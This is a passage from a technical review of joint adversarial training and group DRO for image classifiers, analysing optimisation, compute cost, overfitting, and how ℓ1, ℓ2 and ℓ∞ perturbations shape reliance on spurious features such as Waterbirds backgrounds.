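Operation 7 finds one bad perturbation, holds it fixed and takes the gradient there. This is usually justified by Danskin's theorem, which describes the slope of a maximum. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains that in the convex case, the gradient at any exact maximiser is a valid subgradient, a generalised slope that optimisation methods can use. Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that, for networks, a step against that gradient reduces the loss under attack.

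Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample, in which the loss under attack rises however small the step. Ties show how this can happen. Suppose that two perturbations of an image are equally bad, and that their losses depend on two parameters u and v as follows:

loss under perturbation P = 1 + 2u + v
loss under perturbation Q = 1 − 2u + v

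At u = v = 0, both losses are 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 against P alone gives u = −0.2 and v = −0.1. The loss under P falls to 0.5, but the loss under Q rises to 1.3, so the attacker will now choose Q. Lowering v alone would have reduced both losses. Latorre and colleagues propose using the theorem to compute a better direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes their method as combining the gradients from several adversarial examples of the same image.

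Chiu and Ma's proof cites the corollary that Latorre and colleagues refuted, but the convergence rate still holds in the convex case because it needs only subgradients and allows steps that temporarily raise the loss. Separately, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when PGD only approximates the maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a gradient taken at the wrong point can be zero, which stalls training.

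The experiments matter more in practice. Latorre and colleagues found that plain PGD training still beats their corrected method on networks that combine ReLU activations with batch normalisation, as ResNet-50 does, and that current theory cannot explain why.

### What a training step costs

Chiu and Ma report that their algorithm ran less than 1% slower than ERM, and that its run time was within about 5% of adversarial training's. The comparison with adversarial training is believable, because updating four weights takes almost no time, and Sagawa and colleagues found that the run times of group DRO and ordinary training differed by less than 5%.

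The comparison with ERM is hard to reconcile with the pseudocode. An ordinary training step runs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Adversarial group DRO runs five more of each to build the perturbation. According to *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020), PGD training with K attack steps multiplies the computation per iteration by K + 1, which would be six here. *Fast is better than free* (2020) and Johnson and Rim's *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) put the factor at about K, or five.

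Measured slowdowns can be smaller, because the attack doesn't repeat all the work in an epoch. *Ignition Phase* (2025) timed a ResNet-50 at 19.25 seconds per epoch with ordinary training and 123.85 seconds with a 20-step attack. The attack made each epoch 6.4 times as long, adding about 5.2 seconds per step. At that rate, an epoch with a five-step attack would take about 45 seconds, or 2.4 times the ordinary time.

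Five extra passes could add less than 1% to the run time only if each took less than 0.2% as long as an ordinary step, which already contains one such pass. The two GPUs would have to spend more than 99% of their time on something else, such as waiting for images to load. Chiu and Ma don't describe how they measured the run time. Until someone reproduces the figure, it is safer to plan for training to take two to six times as long as ERM.

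*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) attacks with less computation by using each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the network. It trains on the same batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up. Chiu and Ma's pseudocode keeps the network fixed during all five attack steps, so using this method would require changing their algorithm.

### Memorising 56 images

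Equal sampling repeats images from the smallest group many times. In one epoch's worth of draws on Waterbirds, about 1,200 images come from each group, so the network trains on each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land about 21 times. It trains on each image of a landbird on land about once every three epochs.

The network can memorise a group that small. Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO model, trained with a strong ℓ2 penalty, was still 15.4 points less accurate on test images than on training images in the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Chiu and Ma list no ℓ2 penalty among their settings and mention only early stopping.

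Perturbations might delay memorisation, since the network has to fit a small neighbourhood of each image instead of a single point. But adversarial training has its own overfitting problem. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found on four image datasets that long training seriously reduces accuracy on attacked test images. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the decline begins shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and attributes it to the network memorising the training labels.

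Findings on how to reduce overfitting differ between the two literatures. A strong ℓ2 penalty made group DRO effective on both image datasets, but Rice and colleagues found that neither regularisation nor data augmentation did significantly better than early stopping in adversarial training. Early stopping helps in both cases, so it is the natural choice for joint training. But *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that accuracy on unaltered images keeps improving after accuracy under attack has started to fall, so the best epoch for one kind of robustness may be a poor one for the other.

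*Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) showed that adversarial training can reduce accuracy under attack when data is scarce, even though it helps when there is enough. The result concerns perturbations that people can see, so it suggests a risk at a budget of 2/255 but doesn't establish one.

### Overfitting to the training attack

A network can also learn to resist only the perturbations used in training. The extreme form is catastrophic overfitting, which mostly affects training with single-step attacks. Accuracy against the single-step attack rises, sometimes above accuracy on unaltered images, while accuracy against PGD drops to nearly zero within a few epochs.

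In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to training with perturbations of a fixed size. One of their networks, trained with single-step perturbations of 8/255, remained accurate when the same attack moved pixels by 6/255 but failed badly at 2/255. Training had lowered the loss near the points where the perturbations landed but left it high in between. Varying the step size during training prevented this.

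Adversarial group DRO takes five attack steps, which makes a complete collapse less likely. But the Batch variant starts almost at the unaltered image and reaches the perturbation limit in one step, so its perturbations vary little in size. The Group variant's perturbations vary more because the step length follows the group weight, but they change slowly and by the same amount for every image in a group. Testing the finished model with stronger attacks and with several budgets below the training budget can reveal this kind of overfitting.

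### Noisy weights

Operation 5 estimates a group's loss from a single batch, but with η_q = 0.01 the noise in that estimate has little effect on the group's weight. If the batch loss varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.0, then 100 updates leave a random error of about 10% in the weight, while a real loss gap of 1.0 multiplies it by 2.72. Raising η_q to 0.1 would make the weight adapt ten times as fast, but a single unrepresentative batch could then change it by 10%.

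Mixed batches are riskier because the weight of the most important group would depend on one or two images at a time. In Waterbirds, that group is waterbirds on land. A batch of 110 images drawn in the dataset's natural proportions contains 1.3 of them on average, and 27% of such batches contain none.

The network's updates also become uneven. When one group has a weight of 0.87 and the other three have 0.04 each, one step in four changes the parameters about 20 times as much as the others, for gradients of the same size. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* found that adversarial training already makes gradients larger and more variable than ordinary training does, and this slows the usual optimiser.

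### Choosing when to stop

Chiu and Ma evaluated each model at the epoch with the best "robust metrics" on the validation set, a separate set of images used to choose settings. They don't specify how they weighed worst-group accuracy on unaltered images against worst-group accuracy under attack. Either way, both the training and validation images need group labels, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* considers a drawback of group DRO.

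The validation groups are small. Waterbirds has 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, so one image changes the group's accuracy by 0.75 points. The standard error is about 3 points at a true accuracy of 85% and over 4 points at 60%, which is more typical under attack. CelebA has 182 validation images of blond men. Successive epochs use the same images, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than these standard errors suggest. Still, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that an epoch is better, and the selected epoch's validation accuracy will tend to be too high.

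Waterbirds makes the choice easier than usual because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in its validation set. They warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier. If the 1,199 validation images had the training set's proportions, only 14 would show waterbirds on land, and each would change the accuracy for that group by about 7 percentage points.

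## How the choice of perturbation affects reliance on spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues proved that training a linear model to resist perturbations can push it towards spurious features, depending on the norm that limits the attack. A joint objective is easier to satisfy when this doesn't happen. Their theorem covers adversarial training without groups, but it suggests when a joint objective could avoid the problem.

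The setting is regression, where the model predicts a number Y instead of a label. The input X is a list of Gaussian features with covariance matrix Σ, and

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W

Here ⟨X, θ*⟩ is a weighted sum of the features and W is Gaussian noise with variance σ_w². The true weights θ* are zero on every spurious feature. A linear model predicts ⟨X, θ⟩, and with unlimited data ordinary training finds θ = θ*. The resulting model ignores the spurious features however strongly they correlate with the core ones, so the attack causes any weight they receive in adversarial training.

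### The attack as a penalty on the weights

Write r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ for the model's error on an unaltered input. A perturbation δ changes the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩. If the budget limits δ in the ℓp norm, Hölder's inequality caps this change at ε‖θ‖_q, where ‖θ‖_q is the dual norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Some allowed δ reaches the cap, and −δ reaches it in the opposite direction, so the attacker can always push the prediction further from Y:

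max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of (r − ⟨δ, θ⟩)² = (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)²

The right-hand side expands to r² + 2ε‖θ‖_q |r| + ε²‖θ‖_q². The next step is to average it over the data. The error r is a sum of Gaussian terms, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance

σ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*) + σ_w²

This is the mean squared error on unaltered inputs. The average of |r| is c1σ, where c1 = √(2/π), or about 0.80. The average loss under attack is therefore

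σ² + 2c1εσ‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q²

Setting c2 = 1 − c1², or about 0.36, and completing the square gives the theorem:

adversarial loss = c2σ² + (c1σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Moayeri and colleagues also show that this loss is convex in θ. It depends on the weights only through σ and the dual norm ‖θ‖_q, and it increases with both. Adversarial training will therefore reduce the dual norm even at the expense of a somewhat larger error on unaltered inputs.

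The same tradeoff appears when the attacker can divide the perturbation budget among examples. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) derives the worst-case squared error over Wasserstein balls of every order from 2 to infinity. At order 2, the loss becomes (σ + ε‖θ‖_q)², with σ now measured on the training set. This loss also depends only on σ and the dual norm and increases with both, so the arguments below apply to it too.

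### What each norm rewards

The dual norm measures how far an attacker can move the prediction per unit of budget. An ℓ1 attacker has one total to spend and puts it all on the feature with the largest weight. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every feature by the full ε at once. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between two features therefore has very different effects:

| Attack | Dual norm of the weights | Weight 1 on one feature | Weight 0.5 on each of two |
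|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest absolute weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, a model can reduce the damage by spreading weight over more features, including spurious ones that correlate with the core features. Moayeri and colleagues describe this as a game: if the model used only core features, the attacker would perturb only those, and the untouched spurious features would become useful. An ℓ∞ attacker can perturb the spurious features without perturbing the core features any less, so this advantage disappears.

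Increasing the scale of a spurious feature can restore the model's reliance on it. If the feature's values are three times as large, a perturbation of size ε changes them only a third as much in relative terms, and a third of the weight gives the feature the same effect on the model's output.

Moayeri and colleagues checked this by minimising the loss for a model with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance as the spurious features' share of the sum of squared weights. Larger attack budgets raised this share under ℓ1 and ℓ2. Under ℓ1 it levelled off at the proportion of features that were spurious, as expected from a penalty on only the largest weight. Under ℓ∞ the model did not rely on the spurious features until the researchers scaled them up.

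They then broke the correlations by adding random noise to the mixing matrix that generates the spurious features. An adversarially trained model that used all the features lost more accuracy than one restricted to the core features, under all three norms (for ℓ∞, they had multiplied the spurious features by three). Before they added the noise, either model could be better.

Lasso and ridge regression use similar penalties. Lasso adds the sum of absolute weights to the squared error and tends to set some weights to exactly zero, while ridge regression adds the sum of squared weights and tends to share weight among correlated features. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compared adversarial training with both methods on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. As the strength of the attack or penalty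 varied, the weights from ℓ∞ training followed almost the same paths as lasso's, and those from ℓ2 training resembled ridge regression's.

### One core feature and one spurious feature

A two-feature case, which Moayeri and colleagues don't work through, shows exactly where the norms part ways. Let the core feature have unit variance and let Y equal it plus noise. The spurious feature has standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ with the core feature. With weight a on the core feature and b on the spurious one, the theorem's σ² becomes

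σ² = (1 − a)² − 2(1 − a)sρb + s²b² + σ_w²

Ordinary training gives the core feature a weight of a = 1 and the spurious feature a weight of b = 0. Training against any attack lowers a, because reducing it slightly from 1 adds only (1 − a)² to the squared error, while the dual norm of the weights falls in proportion to 1 − a. For a small enough reduction, the added error is negligible by comparison. The model then underestimates the core feature's effect, and the spurious feature can make up some of the difference.

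Whether the spurious feature is worth using depends on how much it adds to the dual norm. We start from the best model with b = 0 and assume a is between 0 and 1.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is |a| + |b|. Moving a small amount of weight t from the core feature to the spurious one leaves this norm unchanged. The smaller core weight raises σ² by about 2(1 − a)t, and the new spurious weight lowers it by about 2(1 − a)sρt, so the move reduces the loss only if sρ > 1. If sρ ≤ 1, no solution further away is better either, because the loss is convex.

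**ℓ2 attack.** The dual norm is √(a² + b²), which is about a + b²/(2a) for small b. Adding the spurious feature raises the norm in proportion to b² but lowers σ² in proportion to b. For a small enough b, the reduction is larger, so the solution uses the spurious feature for any positive ρ.

Under an ℓ1 attack, the dual norm is the larger of |a| and |b|. The spurious weight doesn't increase this norm unless it exceeds the core weight in magnitude, so again any positive ρ is enough for the classifier to use the spurious feature.

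When the core feature rises by 1, the spurious feature rises by sρ on average. An ℓ∞ attack does the same damage per unit of weight on either feature, so the spurious feature is worth using only if it carries more signal per unit of weight than the core one, which requires sρ > 1. A large scale is therefore necessary but not sufficient. At ρ = 0.5, for example, s has to exceed 2.

With ρ = 0.5, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a budget of 0.5 in each norm, minimising the loss gives these weights:

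| Attack | Core weight, s = 1 | Spurious weight, s = 1 | Core weight, s = 3 | Spurious weight, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.73 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| ℓ2 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| ℓ1 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

The weights for s = 3 apply to a feature with three times the spread. A change of one standard deviation in that feature moves the prediction by 0.06 under ℓ∞ training and by 0.17 under ℓ2 training. Even where the ℓ∞ solution uses the spurious feature, it relies on it much less than the ℓ2 solution does.

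This reliance is harmful when the correlation changes. At s = 1, the ℓ2 solution has a squared error of 0.33 on unaltered inputs. If the correlation reverses to −0.5, the error rises to 0.41. The ℓ∞ solution has an error of 0.32 in both cases.

The condition also fits the scale that Moayeri and colleagues chose. In their shift experiment, a parameter of 0.25 set the strength of the correlation. Applying the same argument to their five features, with positive weights on both core features, gives an ℓ∞ threshold of about 2.85 for the scale. They used 3, just enough for the effect to appear.

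All this holds only for budgets small enough to leave some of the model's weights nonzero. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training sets every weight to zero once the budget reaches a threshold, and Stefansson and colleagues extended the result to Wasserstein balls of finite order. With unlimited data, the threshold is the ℓp norm of the average of XY, divided by the average of |Y|. In the example, its lowest value is 1.12, for the ℓ∞ attack with s = 1.

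Small budgets have a different effect when a model has more parameters than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data exactly, and Ribeiro and colleagues showed that training with any budget below a second threshold produces the one with the smallest dual norm. Under an ℓ2 attack, this solution generally gives some weight to every feature, so even a very small budget can produce a model that uses spurious ones.

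### Why balanced groups would remove the incentive

Now set ρ to 0. The mean squared error becomes

σ² = (1 − a)² + s²b² + σ_w²

Any non-zero spurious weight b raises σ², and moving a weight away from zero never reduces any norm. The best spurious weight is therefore zero under every attack norm, at every scale. In the example, all three attacks give a core weight of 0.73 and a spurious weight of 0. The argument also holds with more features if no spurious feature correlates with any core feature.

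If the groups are exactly balanced, so that waterbirds and landbirds each appear on land as often as on water, the background no longer predicts the label, and relying on it doesn't help the classifier during adversarial training. A joint objective might therefore avoid the conflict between resisting adversarial perturbations and resisting spurious correlations by reweighting the groups.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) weights groups by their losses and does not aim for balance. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) notes that the objective encourages equal losses across groups, not equal weights. According to *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021), DRO is in practice equivalent to ordinary training on a well-chosen distribution of examples, which depends on the details of the problem.

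The two-feature model can show both outcomes. Suppose the data has an aligned group, where ρ = 0.5, and a misaligned group, where ρ = −0.5, with the same noise in each. A positive b raises the loss of the misaligned group, and a negative b raises the loss of the aligned group. Any nonzero b therefore raises the worst-group loss, so b = 0 minimizes the joint objective under every norm, even if the aligned group makes up 95% of the data.

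Now suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the aligned group and 0.25 in the misaligned group, with s = 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The aligned group is harder to predict and remains the worst group, so it alone determines the solution to the joint objective. That solution is the one in the table, with a weight of 0.12 on the spurious feature. Training on the worst group therefore gives no protection against the spurious correlation. Compared with the best core-only model, the misaligned group's squared error on unaltered inputs rises from 0.14 to 0.22, but the joint objective is unaffected because this group's loss is still below the aligned group's.

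On Waterbirds, the more likely problem is that the group weights reverse the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds, which is about 0.87 in the training set. Chiu and Ma's algorithm samples the four groups equally, so if their weights also start equal, the initial correlation is zero. If waterbirds on land later reach a weight of 0.71, with about 0.10 for each of the other groups, the weighted correlation falls to about −0.38 and land becomes a cue for waterbirds. By the two-feature argument, an ℓ2 attack would create an incentive to use even this weaker, reversed cue. An ℓ∞ attack would do so only if the background had a large enough scale, so ℓ∞ is the safer choice when the weights are not exactly balanced.

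Nobody appears to have published a proof about spurious features under the joint objective. The only theorem in Chiu and Ma's paper gives a convergence rate and does not address which features the trained model uses. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) combines group shifts with an adversary, but that adversary corrupts labels rather than inputs. The balancing argument is a reason to expect that joint training can avoid the conflict, but this has to be tested by training models jointly.

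### When ordinary training already relies on the spurious feature

In Moayeri and colleagues' model, ordinary training puts no weight on spurious features, so adversarial training cannot reduce that weight. Yet some of the image classifiers they tested seemed to rely less on backgrounds after ℓ∞ adversarial training, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this. Explaining it requires a model in which ordinary training does put weight on spurious features, which is the mistake group DRO is meant to correct.

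Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a data model with a core feature and a spurious feature. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature has a Gaussian distribution centred at yμ1. The spurious feature is centred at μ2 or −μ2, and the sign of the centre agrees with the label with probability ζ. At ζ = 0.5 the spurious feature carries no information about the label, and at ζ = 0.95 it matches the label as often as the background does in Waterbirds.

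The separability of feature n is m_n = μ_nᵀ Σ_n⁻¹ μ_n, where Σ_n is the feature's covariance. For a one-dimensional feature with unit variance, this is μ_n². A classifier that used only the core feature would be right 84% of the time if m_1 = 1 and 98% of the time if m_1 = 4.

A linear classifier trained for accuracy on this data uses the spurious feature whenever ζ is above 0.5. Unlike the regression model, it receives only a noisy measurement of what determines the label, so the spurious feature helps it predict. Using that feature lowers accuracy on balanced data (ζ = 0.5), which Wang and colleagues use as their measure of robustness to distribution shift.

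Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages:

1. Train a classifier on unaltered data.
2. Perturb every training example once, using the first classifier's gradient, and train a second classifier on the result.

For a linear classifier, the gradient points the same way for every example with the same label, so the attack moves each class by a fixed amount εΔ towards the decision boundary. An ℓ∞ attack moves both features by ε. An ℓ2 attack moves them in proportion to their weights in the first classifier.

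The second classifier's accuracy on the perturbed training data, with weights w, is

accuracy = ½ ( 1 + Σ_a r_a erf( (μ_a − εΔ)ᵀw / √(2wᵀΣw) ) )

The sum runs over the groups a, where r_a is the share of group a and μ_a is its centre for y = +1. The error function, erf, converts a distance from the boundary into a probability. This is Lemma 4 as given in the paper's appendix. The main text omits the factor of one half in front of the sum, which would allow accuracies of up to 150%. Corollary 7, the formula for the accuracy of each group, omits the factor in both the main text and the appendix. The omission would double the differences between classifiers without changing their signs.

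Solving the corrected model for one-dimensional features with unit variance gives the following accuracies on balanced data. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, and the ℓ2 budget is √2 times as large, the ratio Wang and colleagues use to match the two norms.

| m1 (core) | m2 (spurious) | ζ | Trained on unaltered data | After ℓ∞ perturbation | After ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 83.1% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
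| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 63.0% | 57.9% | 57.8% |

These cases follow the pattern that Wang and colleagues report. ℓ∞ perturbations can improve accuracy on balanced data when the correlation is moderate, or when it is severe but the core feature is easier to separate. When the correlation is severe and the spurious feature is easier to separate, perturbations under both norms reduce accuracy. The drop in the last row is much larger than the gains in the other two.

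Roughly, this happens because the attack weakens one feature's signal by a larger fraction than the other's. Among examples labelled +1, the spurious feature averages (2ζ − 1)μ2. In the first row, an ℓ∞ attack cuts this average from 0.4 to 0.3, a loss of 25%. The core feature falls from 1 to 0.9, a loss of only 10%, so the second classifier relies on it more. In the last row, the spurious average falls from 1.8 to 1.7, or about 6%, while the core feature again loses 10%. An ℓ2 attack concentrates on the feature with more weight. In the first row this is the core feature, which loses 14%, compared with 7% for the spurious one.

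This rule of thumb can fail in close cases. With m1 = m2 = 1 and ζ = 0.95, the ℓ∞ attack removes a slightly larger fraction of the spurious signal (11% versus 10%), but the second classifier relies on the spurious feature slightly more than the first.

The balancing argument also applies to this model. At ζ = 0.5, any weight on the spurious feature adds noise without giving the attacker more to overcome, so the linear classifier with the highest accuracy under attack ignores the feature as long as the attacker's budget is smaller than μ1.

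### How good a stand-in are the two stages?

For ℓ∞ attacks on a linear classifier, the two-stage procedure is very close to the real problem. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, so if both classifiers have positive weights on both features, the perturbation computed from the first is also the worst one for the second. The worst ℓ2 perturbation also depends on the sizes of the weights, so the one computed from the first classifier only approximates the worst one for the second.

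*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) supports the idea of training on shifted data. It proves that, for two Gaussian classes, the most accurate classifier under an ℓ∞ attack is the ordinary optimal classifier for classes with shifted centres. But the shift comes from solving the full min-max problem, and each class is a single cluster with no spurious groups.

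Wang and colleagues tested their analysis on synthetic data with two features. They trained linear classifiers with the two-stage procedure and, separately, with standard adversarial training. The results of both methods broadly matched the theory. A few settings showed improvements under ℓ2 attacks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise.

That is plausible because the effects are small. Their theoretical maps use a budget of 0.01, a tenth of the one in the table above, and at that budget the gains in the first two rows would be at most a few hundredths of a percentage point. The experiments support the predicted direction of the effect but don't show that ℓ∞ training would improve a practical classifier by a useful amount.

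### From separate features to pixels

Both analyses give the core and spurious features separate coordinates. Moayeri and colleagues point out that real features can be entangled. For example, an object's colour may be a spurious cue, but it occupies the same pixels as the object's shape, so an attacker who changes those pixels disturbs both. Backgrounds are closer to what the analyses assume, since they mostly occupy their own part of the image.

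The linear models also take the features as given, while a deep network learns its features during training and can change their scale. This matters especially for the ℓ∞ results, because the condition sρ > 1 depends on how much an attacker must change the pixels to alter a feature, which can differ from how prominent the feature looks. For example, a forest can fill most of a photograph, but an attacker can still easily disguise it from a network that recognises it by fine texture.

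Moayeri and colleagues analyse the expected loss rather than training on a limited dataset, so their theorem leaves out the memorisation that makes group DRO difficult on Waterbirds. Wang and colleagues restrict their experiments to synthetic data because separability is hard to measure in real images. The 95% match between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds is near the severe end of the range of correlation strengths they consider. At that strength, their theory predicts a small gain from ℓ∞ perturbations if the birds are easier to separate than the backgrounds, and a loss if the backgrounds are easier.

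## What adversarial training alone does in image classifiers

In the linear theory, ℓ2 adversarial training makes a model rely more on spurious features, and ℓ∞ training does so only if the scale of those features is large enough. Moayeri and colleagues tested whether deep networks behave the same way by measuring how much twenty adversarially trained classifiers depend on backgrounds. None of these networks used groups in training, so the results show what a joint objective would have to correct.

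The twenty networks are ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Each architecture has five versions trained against ℓ2 attacks, five trained against ℓ∞ attacks and an ordinarily trained baseline. Accuracy on unaltered photographs falls as the budget rises, by similar amounts in the two norms:

| ℓ2 budget | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ budget | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) |
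|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | None | 75.8 |
| 0.25 | 74.1 | 0.5/255 | 73.7 |
| 0.5 | 73.2 | 1/255 | 72.1 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 2/255 | 69.1 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 4/255 | 63.9 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 8/255 | 54.5 |

### Swapped backgrounds

ImageNet-9 is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, with variants that place the objects on new backgrounds. The new background comes from another photograph of the same class in Mixed-Same images and from a photograph of a random class in Mixed-Rand images. The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand, so it measures how much accuracy a model loses when the background no longer matches the object.

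Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger background gap than the ordinarily trained baselines, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. Moayeri and colleagues also divided the gap by Mixed-Same accuracy, because a less accurate model has less to lose. By that measure, the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%, and its baseline lost 9.7%.

Other architectures gave similar results, including five trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. A wider ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had an absolute gap 50% larger than its baseline's, although some wide networks had smaller gaps after adversarial training.

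On Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues compared accuracy on the majority group (birds on their usual background) with accuracy on the minority group (birds on the other background). All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger accuracy gap than their baselines.

In the Waterbirds experiment, Moayeri and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on the skewed training set, for 10 epochs according to the main text and 15 according to the appendix. They froze the layers below it to preserve the networks' resistance to attack. They didn't reweight the groups, so the experiment doesn't test a joint objective. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues found that group DRO works mainly through the final layer in ordinary networks. Retraining the final layers of the same twenty networks with group weights would be a first step towards a joint objective and would take little compute.

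### How much is due to lower accuracy?

Adversarially trained models make more mistakes than ordinary ones on all kinds of images, which makes the two hard to compare. Moayeri and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing each model's accuracy on two further test sets by its accuracy on ImageNet. ImageNet-C applies noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs, which damages both objects and backgrounds but leaves the correlation between them intact. ObjectNet contains new photographs of household objects, taken in people's homes with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The ratio was roughly constant across models on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet it was lower for adversarially trained models. They concluded that adversarial training makes models less robust to a distribution shift specifically when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

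This conclusion assumes that the ratio would stay constant for ordinary models of lower accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues used a different correction in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They evaluated 204 ImageNet models, converted each accuracy a to its log-odds, log(a/(1 − a)), and fitted a line to the ordinarily trained models. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the new test set minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ImageNet score.

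On a line like this, the ratio can fall with accuracy even when effective robustness doesn't change. Suppose the line has a slope of one and passes through a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet and 30% on ObjectNet. A model on the same line with 56% on ImageNet would get about 15% on ObjectNet. Its ratio would be 0.26 instead of 0.39 only because it is less accurate. These figures are invented, but adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lowers a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by about 20 points.

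The ImageNet-9 result could have the same problem. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work which concluded that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. If ImageNet-9 followed a log-odds line with a slope of one, a model that lost 9.7% of its 86% Mixed-Same accuracy would fall on the same line as a weaker model that lost 18.7% of its 70% accuracy. That gap is nearly the whole difference reported for ResNet-50, although the real Mixed-Same accuracies and trend may be different.

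Lower accuracy can't easily explain the difference between the norms. Each ℓ2 model has an ℓ∞ counterpart of similar accuracy, yet larger gaps were much more common among the ℓ2 models on both ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds. This is the best evidence in the study that the choice of perturbation affects reliance on backgrounds. Whether ℓ∞ training increases this reliance at all is less clear, because only five or six out of ten ℓ∞ models had larger gaps, which is close to an even split.

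Taori and colleagues checked this more directly on ObjectNet. Among models with some robustness intervention or extra training data, they found a correlation of −0.26 between resistance to attack and effective robustness. The negative sign agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' result, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 7% of the variation. ObjectNet is also an imperfect test of background reliance because it includes objects seen from unusual angles, which look different on any background.

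### Adding noise to objects and backgrounds

Another way to test how much a classifier relies on a region is to corrupt that region and measure how much accuracy falls. Moayeri and colleagues did this with two datasets that mark where the relevant object or feature is. RIVAL10 has ten broad classes and outlines of the objects. Salient ImageNet-1M covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and has soft masks over the core features.

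Relative foreground sensitivity, the measure used on RIVAL10, is the accuracy lost to noise on the object minus the accuracy lost to noise on the background. It is normalised so that a model's general tolerance of noise doesn't dominate the result. Relative core sensitivity is the equivalent measure on Salient ImageNet-1M. A lower score on either means the model relies more on the spurious regions.

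The scores on RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M both fell as the ℓ2 budget rose. For ℓ∞ models, only the RIVAL10 score fell. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that spurious features have a smaller scale when there are a thousand classes, because a small change to a background can make it match one of the many other classes. They also suggest that background correlations are weaker in the larger dataset. Either explanation would fit the two-feature model, in which both scale and correlation matter under ℓ∞ training.

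But the RIVAL10 test required training a new final layer for the ten classes, while the Salient ImageNet-1M test used the networks unchanged. This extra training, rather than the scale of the features, could explain some of the difference in results.

### A spurious cue that helps under attack

In a separate experiment, Moayeri and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether a spurious feature can make a model harder to attack. They made most CIFAR-10 images from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and gave the remaining images the opposite tint. They trained ResNet-18s in the ordinary way on datasets whose ratios of majority to minority images ranged from 1:1, where the tint doesn't predict the class, to strongly skewed. At 19:1, the tint identifies the correct half of the classes 95% of the time.

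The attacked test images had the same correlation between tint and class as the training images. The model's accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation, and it rose more under attack, where the accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times the gap on unattacked images. Making images brighter or darker instead of tinting them gave the same pattern.

The size of the tint is a likely explanation. The tint adds 0.25 to one colour channel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64/255. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could undo only an eighth of that change, but could badly distort the finer details that distinguish one class from another. A network that uses the tint therefore has a cue that the attacker can't easily erase, although the attacker may still mislead it in other ways.

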